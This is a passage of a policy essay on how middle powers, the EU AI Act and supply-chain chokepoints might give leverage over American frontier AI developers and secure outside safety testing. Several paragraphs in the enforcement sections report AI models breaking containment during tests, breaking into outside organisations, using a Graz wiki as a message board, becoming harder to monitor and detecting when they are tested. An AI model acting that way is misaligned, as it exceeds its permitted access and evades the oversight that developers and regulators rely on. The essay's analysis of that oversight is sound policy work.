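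Leading AI companies agreed to the review system at a White House meeting in early August. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders cannot see which models are covered or who the trusted partners are. Canada or Japan, for example, could not check whether its own testing institute was a trusted partner.

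| Means | Example in 2026 | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | The order to Anthropic in June | Yes, though its legal basis is disputed |
| Request to limit a release | GPT-5.6 in June | No. The White House says companies decide when to release models |
| Government review before release | The system agreed in August | No. The White House calls it voluntary |
| Approval of early-access partners | Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes from July | Not formally. The White House calls it voluntary, but CNBC's sources say companies need approval |
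| Request to keep models from foreign testers | AISI in September | No, though Anthropic appears to have complied |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, regards the GPT-5.6 release as de facto government approval. That is a reasonable description of the effect, since Anthropic had just lost its best products overnight and refusing would have been risky for OpenAI. But there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with a similar order, and Axios' source said the company had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic's models were withdrawn.

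### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. The British government played the matter down and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

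On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

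This was at least partly new to the British, since AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch in June and GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. The official may have meant that American agencies had always gone first, which would be consistent with both tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched these models on 22 September, so any AISI test after that date would come too late for flaws to be fixed before release.

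On 11 October, 17 days after the first news report, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. AISI probably went without Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for closer to six weeks, because Anthropic had been withholding it since at least 1 September. Anthropic may have first withheld the model for its own reasons, although Politico treated this as a sign that the company was complying with the White House.

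A rule that only gave American testers earlier access could still leave foreign testers with too little time. Suppose Larkfield, the invented American developer, plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 May and to the public on 15 May. US agencies could have it from 1 April. A foreign institute would have two weeks before public release if it counted as a trusted partner, and no time if it did not. By comparison, AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 took from May to August.

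### What changed Washington's mind?

There is little public evidence about the October reversal. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that it followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Reuters' account of the same story, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), gives no cause. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

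The lobbying could plausibly have worked, but the order of events does not prove it. Britain had also lobbied in June, without success. The September request was easier to drop because it concerned one trusted institute, whereas in June Britain wanted an exemption from an order that applied to the whole world. Britain also had diplomatic assets unrelated to AI testing, such as its 2027 G20 presidency.

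The reversal may also have had domestic causes. If the delay was meant to secure American systems first, it may have become unnecessary once agencies finished that work. That would explain why AISI could see particular models, but not why developers could again share new ones before release. The administration's attitude to AI safety may also have been changing. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer position on international AI safety.

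Perhaps American officials also decided they would miss AISI's work. Miles Brundage, who proposed the merger of frontier projects, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. But no American official has publicly given this as a reason.

No account of the reversal mentions a joint protest or a pooled resource. Britain and Canada renewed their security partnership on 13 October, and nine countries signed the Paris Declaration in November, so both came too late to have caused it. Other members of the network of testing institutes may have complained in private. But if testing capacity helped persuade Washington, it was mostly capacity that Britain had paid for itself. At most, pooling may have helped by making AISI, as the network's coordinator, a little more useful to the Americans, but nobody has reported this.

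### Pressure on rival groups

The United States also wants its allies to organise around American technology. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the UK were among the first to sign. The declaration covers supplies and investment, so a country can support it and still run a testing institute or join a shared laboratory.

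A draft State Department letter, reported in August 2026, opposed "duplicative initiatives", which suggests less tolerance of other groups. Officials often change or abandon drafts, so the letter is weak evidence of settled policy. But the phrase is broad, and Washington could apply it to a joint laboratory or an independent testing body as well as to a competing supply-chain agreement. A government that depends on American models might avoid such a project even without a formal objection.

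Testing institutes are vulnerable to this kind of suspicion. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, according to The Next Web, a British-led network that needs early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The United States belongs to the network, which should reduce the suspicion, but a new group without American members would not have that protection.

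In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed another group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Middle powers could use the prospect of joining to seek better terms from Washington. This would be risky for any country that wants to test American models, because closer cooperation with China would give US officials a security reason to refuse access. Membership could not replace that access, since China has no authority over Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

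An intergovernmental organisation might be more useful for influencing Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are widely available and only a few months behind the best American ones. But institutes can already test these models without joining one. To improve a model's safeguards before release, they would need Chinese companies to share it early, and a seat in the organisation does not guarantee that.

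### Access by permission

Sceptics see the events of 2026 as proof that foreign testers work only with American permission. McBride called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start" and said no serious British AI strategy would rely on AISI for more than two years. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and he instead wants governments to make independent testing compulsory.

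The restrictions have been lifted, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw foreign access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), and the White House could repeat its September request with a phone call. Disputes unrelated to AI safety could also hinder access. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get models earlier if it regulated online speech less.

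The more hopeful reading, which has some merit, is that Washington gave way so quickly because foreign testing is valuable to it. AISI has found flaws in American models that were already undergoing heavy testing, and finding them before release spares American hospitals and banks from having to face them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outside testers will also need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. An institute that already has the staff and developers' trust would be hard to replace.

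However, the June reversal provides almost no evidence about the value of foreign testing. Washington refused Britain's request, dealt with Anthropic directly, and then restored the models to everyone. It had good commercial reasons to restore them, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Only the October reversal concerned foreign testers, so the hopeful reading depends on one case whose cause is unknown.

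Competition probably protects ordinary foreign customers better than it protects testers. Kimi K3, which a Chinese company released in July, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it burdened its own companies while others ignored its rules. If Washington cuts off foreign customers for long, they can switch to Chinese models, and American developers lose revenue. Those developers lose much less if AISI has no access to a model, and they may even save some work.

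The two readings are compatible, because Washington can cut off access but usually doesn't want to. AISI's work is valuable enough that Britain will probably have early access most of the time. But access is least secure when a model is unusually dangerous, because American officials most want to keep such models to themselves, even though foreign testers would have the most to contribute then. AISI's influence therefore still fails the third question in the test of leverage.

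Pooling could make Washington either more or less willing to provide access. A joint institute that did something CAISI could not, such as testing safeguards in dozens of languages, would give Washington a better reason to cooperate. If the institute also tried to decide when American companies could release their models, it would look much more like the foreign control that McBride thinks Washington fears. Institutes can keep testing open-weight models whatever Washington decides.

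## Can law and market access make outside testing binding?

A state that hosts no frontier developer can still decide what companies may sell to its residents. If it makes outside testing a condition of sale, a developer must accept the tests or lose the market. Such a law would give a testing institute the power to require tests, which AISI lacks. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this than any other middle power's law.

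Italy showed in 2023 that this kind of pressure can work on an AI company. On 31 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. When the service returned four weeks later, OpenAI had added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. It probably would not have made these changes that month without the order. But the changes were easy to make and concerned privacy and children more than dangerous capabilities, so the case doesn't show that a regulator could hold back a frontier model.

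### What a developer stands to lose

How much a developer will accept depends on what the market is worth to it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented American developer, sells $50 billion of AI services a year. The five states that want to test its models account for $10 billion of this, on which Larkfield makes a profit of $3 billion. The states can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales, which is the AI Act's limit for most large developers:

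3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

If the test costs Larkfield $200 million in staff time and lost sales, it will submit the model. If the testers want a delay that would cost $2 billion, a single fine is cheaper than obeying, so the states have to threaten to close their markets. That threat works because losing those markets would cost Larkfield $3 billion a year. But if the delay would cost $4 billion, Larkfield does better to leave those markets.

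Market access is most useful for enforcing conditions that cost a developer less than it earns in that market. A few weeks of outside testing probably costs less than that, but a long pause in development probably costs more unless the market is very large.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, though it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is about as capable as models above it. This power has become more important as developers find ways to train strong models with less computing. An open-weight release does not exempt a model that poses systemic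 risk.

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must secure their models and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Systemic risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

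These duties are binding, but companies do most of the testing themselves, and they do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The main provision for outside testing is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip the test if it searched early enough and failed to find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators can legitimately exempt companies from outside testing.

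Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list included no Chinese developer. The Act still applies to companies that refuse, but they must prove compliance another way.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is still working out who counts as a qualified evaluator. In July 2026 it proposed scoring evaluators on their expertise and on their independence from the developer's money and management, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It will hold another workshop in January 2027 about evaluators who work inside a company for long periods. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks what such evaluators should be able to see, what they should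 be free to publish and when a company may redact their findings. Whether an outside test is useful depends on these details, which the EU has not settled.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission can also test a model itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes four powers:

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
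| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a company for refusing access or for giving incomplete or misleading answers, without proving that the model is dangerous. This makes it harder for a developer to block an investigation by withholding information. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds a formal dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

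Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026) reports that a regulation of 20 July 2026 sets out how evaluations will work, including access through APIs. API access is enough to test how a model on sale responds to ordinary users. To run deeper tests like those AISI ran on OpenAI's safeguards, the Commission would also need versions with some protections removed and people who know how to test them.

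### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

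The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received a request, and that most of them had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office.

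OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to the Commission about their models' break-ins at outside organisations, and both had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

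The Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, helped write the questions. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

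Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September a Commission spokesman had mentioned recalling models "in extreme cases", but by early December the Commission had not announced a fine, restriction or recall under these rules.

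The investigations may fail because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore doubt the Commission can act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act also states that its exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models reached real companies, although the developers had not planned this. If the Commission wins this argument, it will have some say over how American laboratories run their most dangerous tests; otherwise, its power will begin only when a model goes on the market.

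### Has the Act changed anything yet?

Two early signs suggest that developers take the Act seriously. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU had sought access to Mythos for months before June. ENISA's tests became public less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand them. The law may have helped secure access, but neither company is known to have cited it as a reason for granting access, and both have shared models with Britain without being legally required to. ENISA is also not known to have found a flaw that either company then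 fixed.

The incident report is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's leaders knew about the Graz incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

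The EU has also softened other parts of the Act. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. National governments have been slow too. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervision. This matters less for frontier models, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for them.

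### Twenty jurisdictions, one binding duty to evaluate

No other middle power has a comparable law. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a jurisdiction had no rule on one of these subjects, and local experts checked many of the results.

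Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and eleven cover all four. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Outside the EU, binding rules mostly apply to the organisations that use AI. If a bank's chatbot fails, for example, the bank may have to tell its regulator, but the company that trained the model has no obligation to the regulator. Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the public bodies involved got their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue. Their figures count strong and trivial provisions equally, but the gap between the EU and everyone else is too wide for this to explain it.

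South Korea has gone part of the way toward making outside testing binding. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would matter little to a frontier developer.

Britain has the strongest testers but no law requiring companies to let them test. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It has not yet passed any, so AISI's testing remains voluntary. Ministers may fear that companies would stop cooperating if testing were compulsory. That was a stronger reason to keep it voluntary before September 2026, when AISI lost early access to American models even though it had never compelled anyone.

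### Do European rules spread?

Supporters of the AI Act hope that companies will follow it everywhere, as many did with the EU's privacy law, a pattern scholars call the Brussels effect. Those companies had rebuilt their data systems to comply, and running a second, laxer system for other countries was not worth the trouble.

EU rules may have less influence outside Europe for AI than for other products. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra documentation, which costs little once the model exists. Iradukunda disagrees, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

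Whether a European rule changes what a company does elsewhere probably depends on the duty it imposes. A company cannot protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe, and training a model to be honest only in Europe would take extra work. If a European tester finds a flaw in the model, the cheapest repair will often be one that applies to all users. But a developer can easily vary its filters, reports and release dates by country. A European demand for better security would therefore probably improve security elsewhere too, while a demand for a delay might delay the model only in Europe.

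### How Europe reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX

European states have long shared a regulator that can ground an American company's aircraft even if the company and its home regulator object. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, two days after the second of its fatal crashes. That same day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), EASA's American counterpart, said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so the next day.

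EASA had previously relied heavily on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. For the MAX, it insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself. It reviewed more of the flight controls than just the software that had caused the crashes, and flew its own tests in September 2020. It let the MAX return in January 2021, more than two months after the FAA did.

In each crash, a faulty sensor led the software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Both regulators required many of the same changes. Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors and let pilots override it. It also had to separate some of the wiring and add a warning for when the sensors disagree, and pilots needed new training.

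EASA added its own conditions. It allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that could distract them, and it temporarily banned autopilot use in certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of sensor data, which EASA had pressed for and the FAA had not required before the aircraft's return.

Boeing's case is a better example of leverage than anything yet seen in AI. Boeing changed a design because EASA, the European regulator, demanded more than the FAA, its home regulator, had accepted. Refusing would have meant giving up its European customers. But EASA acted after two fatal crashes, when the FAA's reputation was badly damaged and few Americans wanted to defend Boeing. EASA might have found the same demands much harder to enforce before the crashes.

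### One authorisation for medicines

The European Medicines Agency offers a model for pooling expertise. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the EU makes one application. The agency's main committee has a member from every EU state, plus Iceland and Norway, and picks two members from different countries to lead the assessment. Scientists from their national agencies do much of the work, and the other members can challenge their findings. The committee has up to 210 days to finish the assessment, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then decides whether to authorise the drug for the whole EU.

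Under the EU's shared drug review, a small country benefits from experts it could never employ, and the company avoids 27 separate reviews. The company also has a strong reason to answer every question, because it cannot sell the drug until the process ends. AI institutes already divide the scientific work of their joint tests in a similar way, but those tests do not lead to a decision that any company has to wait for.

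| | EASA | EMA | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company get approval before it sells? | Yes | Yes, from the Commission on EMA's advice | No | No |
| Who has to make the case? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The developer documents its safety work; the Commission must show a breach | AISI has to find the flaw |
| Can the body's findings stop a product? | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission | No |
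| Main source of money | Fees from industry | Fees from industry | EU budget | UK government |
| Approximate staff | 800 | 900 | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | Just over 100 technical staff |

The most important difference is probably the burden of proof. The EMA can rely on companies' clinical trials instead of running its own because regulators have spent decades agreeing on what a good trial looks like and can inspect trial sites. Aviation has equally detailed standards. AI has no agreed test that a model must pass, and the best models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. A law that copied the EMA's approval process today would require officials to approve or reject models without a reliable basis.

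Fees would be easier to copy. If developers paid for each evaluation, the AI Office could hire more testers as companies released more models. The money would have to go through a public body, so that no tester depended on pleasing a particular company.

### Would developers leave?

Companies have kept products out of Europe before. Apple delayed its main AI features there for months, citing EU competition law, and Meta withheld some of its open-weight models over what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Frontier developers could do the same with their best models. European companies would then have worse tools than their American competitors, and would probably blame the EU.

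Apple's dispute, though, ended in a late launch. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them wealthy, and a developer that leaves gives its competitors a chance to win those customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed the Code before the Commission could fine anyone, so they evidently found its demands acceptable.

Excluding a dangerous model from the European market only partly protects Europeans. A criminal abroad could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's staff could not use it to find security flaws first. Banning a model with strong hacking abilities might therefore leave Europe less safe. This makes the Commission's threat to withdraw such a model less believable to developers than its threat to impose a fine.

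### Would Washington retaliate?

According to Stan, President Trump has objected to European fines on American technology companies and threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. In December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's social media law, from entering the United States. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that large antitrust penalties had annoyed Trump again by the time AI enforcement began. Leicht, the critic of outside attempts to constrain frontier developers, considers enforcement against them politically fragile. The slow start to enforcement since August is consistent with his view, though a new regulator might also move slowly because it wants to be sure of its first case.

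Defenders can point out that American politics is shifting. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. California also has a law on catastrophic risks and safety incidents at frontier developers, so the US government cannot easily portray such duties as purely European. A fine would be easier to defend if a model had broken into European computers than if a document was missing.

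Besides imposing tariffs, the United States could forbid a developer to show an unreleased model to the AI Office, as it briefly did with AISI. The EU could then keep the model off its market, but it could not make the company break American law. The Commission's power over models already on sale is more secure, because the United States can hardly object to officials in Brussels querying a model that anyone there can buy, unless it is also willing to end the sales.

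### Who would do the testing?

A power to evaluate is of little use without enough skilled staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with the new powers had 36 staff just before enforcement began. McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, which may be a different count of the same team. Pour Demain, a Brussels-focused group, recommended at least 160 people by 2030, according to Lawfare.

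A rough calculation shows why 36 is too few. Suppose the main developers release 20 important models or major updates a year, and that a thorough test of each takes six people three months:

20 models × 6 people × 0.25 years = 30 person-years

That would leave six people to read the replies of more than 30 companies, investigate incidents, check security and prepare for court. If the Commission tests only a few models, it has to trust the developers' own reports on the rest. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others complained that the most demanding duties already depend on companies' own declarations. They called for public capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk.

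Pooled testing capacity would make the biggest difference here. The EU already has some testing capacity outside the AI Office. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). National institutes in France and elsewhere could test for particular risks or in particular languages, much as national medicines agencies take on work for EMA. The shared supercomputers could run the tests of open-weight models, which would serve safety more directly than training another mid-sized model.

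Shared capacity would also close the gap in the Code of Practice. If several states kept a trained team ready, a developer could no longer skip an outside test by arguing that it had found no qualified evaluator. Public funding would make the team easier to accept as independent. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so some of them could come from countries with no such law of their own. AISI doesn't have the AI Office's powers, but its staff have the experience that the Office most lacks.

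Combining testing with enforcement could make companies less open with testers. OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access knowing that AISI could not fine the company for what the testers found. If the same testers also worked for a regulator, OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise it to share only what the law required. The AI Office could reduce this problem by keeping its testers separate from the officials who set penalties, and by promising not to punish companies for flaws they report and repair quickly. Aviation regulators offer similar protection to pilots who report their own honest mistakes.

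## Could supply-chain positions back a joint demand, and would the coalition hold?

The EU's market law gives it some leverage over developers, but it cannot make an American company defy an order from Washington. A threat to supplies would put pressure on Washington directly. American developers train their models on chips that depend on Dutch machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. The states where these suppliers are based could, in principle, demand a safety change and slow deliveries until they got it. No group of middle powers has tried this, so the evidence is mostly about which supplies each state controls and what it would stand to lose.

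### The chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control and that is slow to replace. The strongest one in AI is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside an AI chip and supplies data fast enough to keep up with its processing. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on which lithography prints the pattern.

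| What advanced AI chips need | Main holders | Approximate share | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10 years or more |
| Optics for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | 10 years or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80%, with most of the rest from the American company Micron | 3–5 years |
| Advanced photoresist | Several Japanese companies | 90% | Several years |
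| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 5 years or more |

The shares are rough industry figures, and the replacement times are guesses based on how long the current suppliers took to build their positions. ASML, for example, spent about two decades developing EUV machines before chipmakers used them in mass production.

A chokepoint also has to affect developers soon enough to matter. Factories that already have EUV machines could keep making chips without new ones, so a Dutch ban on sales would mainly slow expansion. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would hurt sooner. Cutting the supply of high-bandwidth memory would probably work fastest, because every new AI chip needs its own.

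These threats are hard to target precisely. Most EUV machines go to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch export ban would first hurt two likely members of the coalition. A chip shortage would also affect every American developer, including any that had already agreed to the safety change.

Having a supplier's headquarters or factory in a country does not by itself give the government control over it, as Liu and Turobov (2026) point out. Their *AI supply chain country report* divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries take part in each. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts activities for four elements, while its own companies supply one.

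A government usually needs a legal power such as export licensing to use a supply-chain position as leverage. The Netherlands and Japan used such powers in 2023 to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But they did so at the urging of the United States, and acting against its wishes would be much harder.

### How far American law reaches

Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the US Commerce Department can require a licence for goods that a foreign company makes with certain American technology, even if they never enter the United States. Brookings notes that these rules cover some chipmaking equipment. Washington exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a broader version of the rules in December 2024, but it could withdraw the exemption.

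US export rules let Washington block a sale but not force one, so the Dutch government could still stop a Dutch company from supplying an American chipmaker. But a supplier that lost American customers would want to sell more to China, and Washington could forbid many of those sales.

The suppliers' reliance on American technology also makes it easy for the United States to retaliate. ASML makes key parts of its EUV light source in San Diego. If Washington blocked exports of those parts, ASML could not finish new EUV machines.

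### Sites, power and public purchasing

American developers also need places to build data centres, and British Progress says they are short of sites, electricity and public tolerance. It proposes "compute for access" deals, in which Britain would offer them favourable terms for building there in return for guaranteed access to their models. If Washington restricted access again, the developers would have reason to lobby against the restriction, because they would have investments in Britain and contracts to honour.

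Data-centre sites are much easier to replace than lithography machines, because a developer can build in another country. Britain is also not an especially attractive location. British Progress cites an estimate by Carnegie researchers that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer.

Caffarra rejects a similar bargain for Europe. She expects whoever controls the models and the computers to capture most of the value, even if Europe contributes its factories and industrial data. Her argument is about money, but it also applies to safety, because a government whose factories run on a developer's models will find it harder to threaten that developer.

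Public purchasing is a more flexible asset. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, or 13.6 per cent of the EU's GDP, according to Brookings. Most of that has nothing to do with AI, so the total greatly overstates the pressure they could put on a developer. But a group of governments could agree to buy only models that had passed a joint test, without raising new money.

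World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, as Brookings warns, though they allow exceptions for security. A safety test that applied to every supplier would be easier to defend than a preference for European ones.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of these assets depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describe four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. They call the scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

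In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead. More computing power brings dramatic gains, and the leaders learn to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to limit who can use the models as they become more useful for hacking and war. Allies may be able to negotiate access for their government agencies, but their citizens get much less. A country that supplies something the American AI industry needs has a better chance of keeping its access.

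If the gap were smaller, a country that lost American models could switch to cheap alternatives, so it would have less need to bargain. It would gain more from adopting AI quickly. But chip suppliers would still have something to sell, because open-weight models need hardware too. Slower progress would give countries more time to build a supply-chain position, as Taiwan did after investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

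The Carnegie paper concludes that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that most threaten middle powers' economic and political standing. On this view, a chokepoint is a kind of insurance, which is a good reason to invest in one before knowing which future will arrive, though most countries cannot create a company like ASML at will.

At present, progress is fast but the gap between public models is fairly small. If developers kept more of their strongest models private, or the US government restricted them again, the world could quickly move towards Chokepoint World.

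### Deterring a cut-off or demanding a change

Brookings agrees that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply things the United States needs, but advises them not to treat these as "instruments of pressure". It thinks threats would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. It could also use Section 232, the trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Brookings would prefer middle powers to make mutual dependence more visible and better organised, so that both sides have a reason for restraint.

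Bertoldi and Buti (2026) are more optimistic about collective pressure. In *The promise of a middle-power alliance*, they argue that a united alliance would have considerable leverage because each member would have outsize influence over a particular domain.

The disagreement matters more for safety than for access. If middle powers only want to discourage Washington from cutting them off, they may not need to threaten anything, because American officials know where the machines and memory come from. But if they want a developer to delay a model or accept an outside test, someone has to state the demand and the consequence of refusing it. If middle powers followed Brookings' advice, they could still protect their access but would give up most of their leverage over safety.

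### Five states and one demand

Suppose five states demand that Larkfield, the invented American developer, and its competitors submit new models to a joint testing institute, and threaten to slow supplies of machines, memory and materials. The demand succeeds only if all five hold firm, in which case each state gains 10. Each state that holds firm also loses 3 to American retaliation, which a state can avoid by leaving.

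| A state's choice | All four others hold | At least one other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Leave | 0, plus any side deal | 0, plus any side deal |

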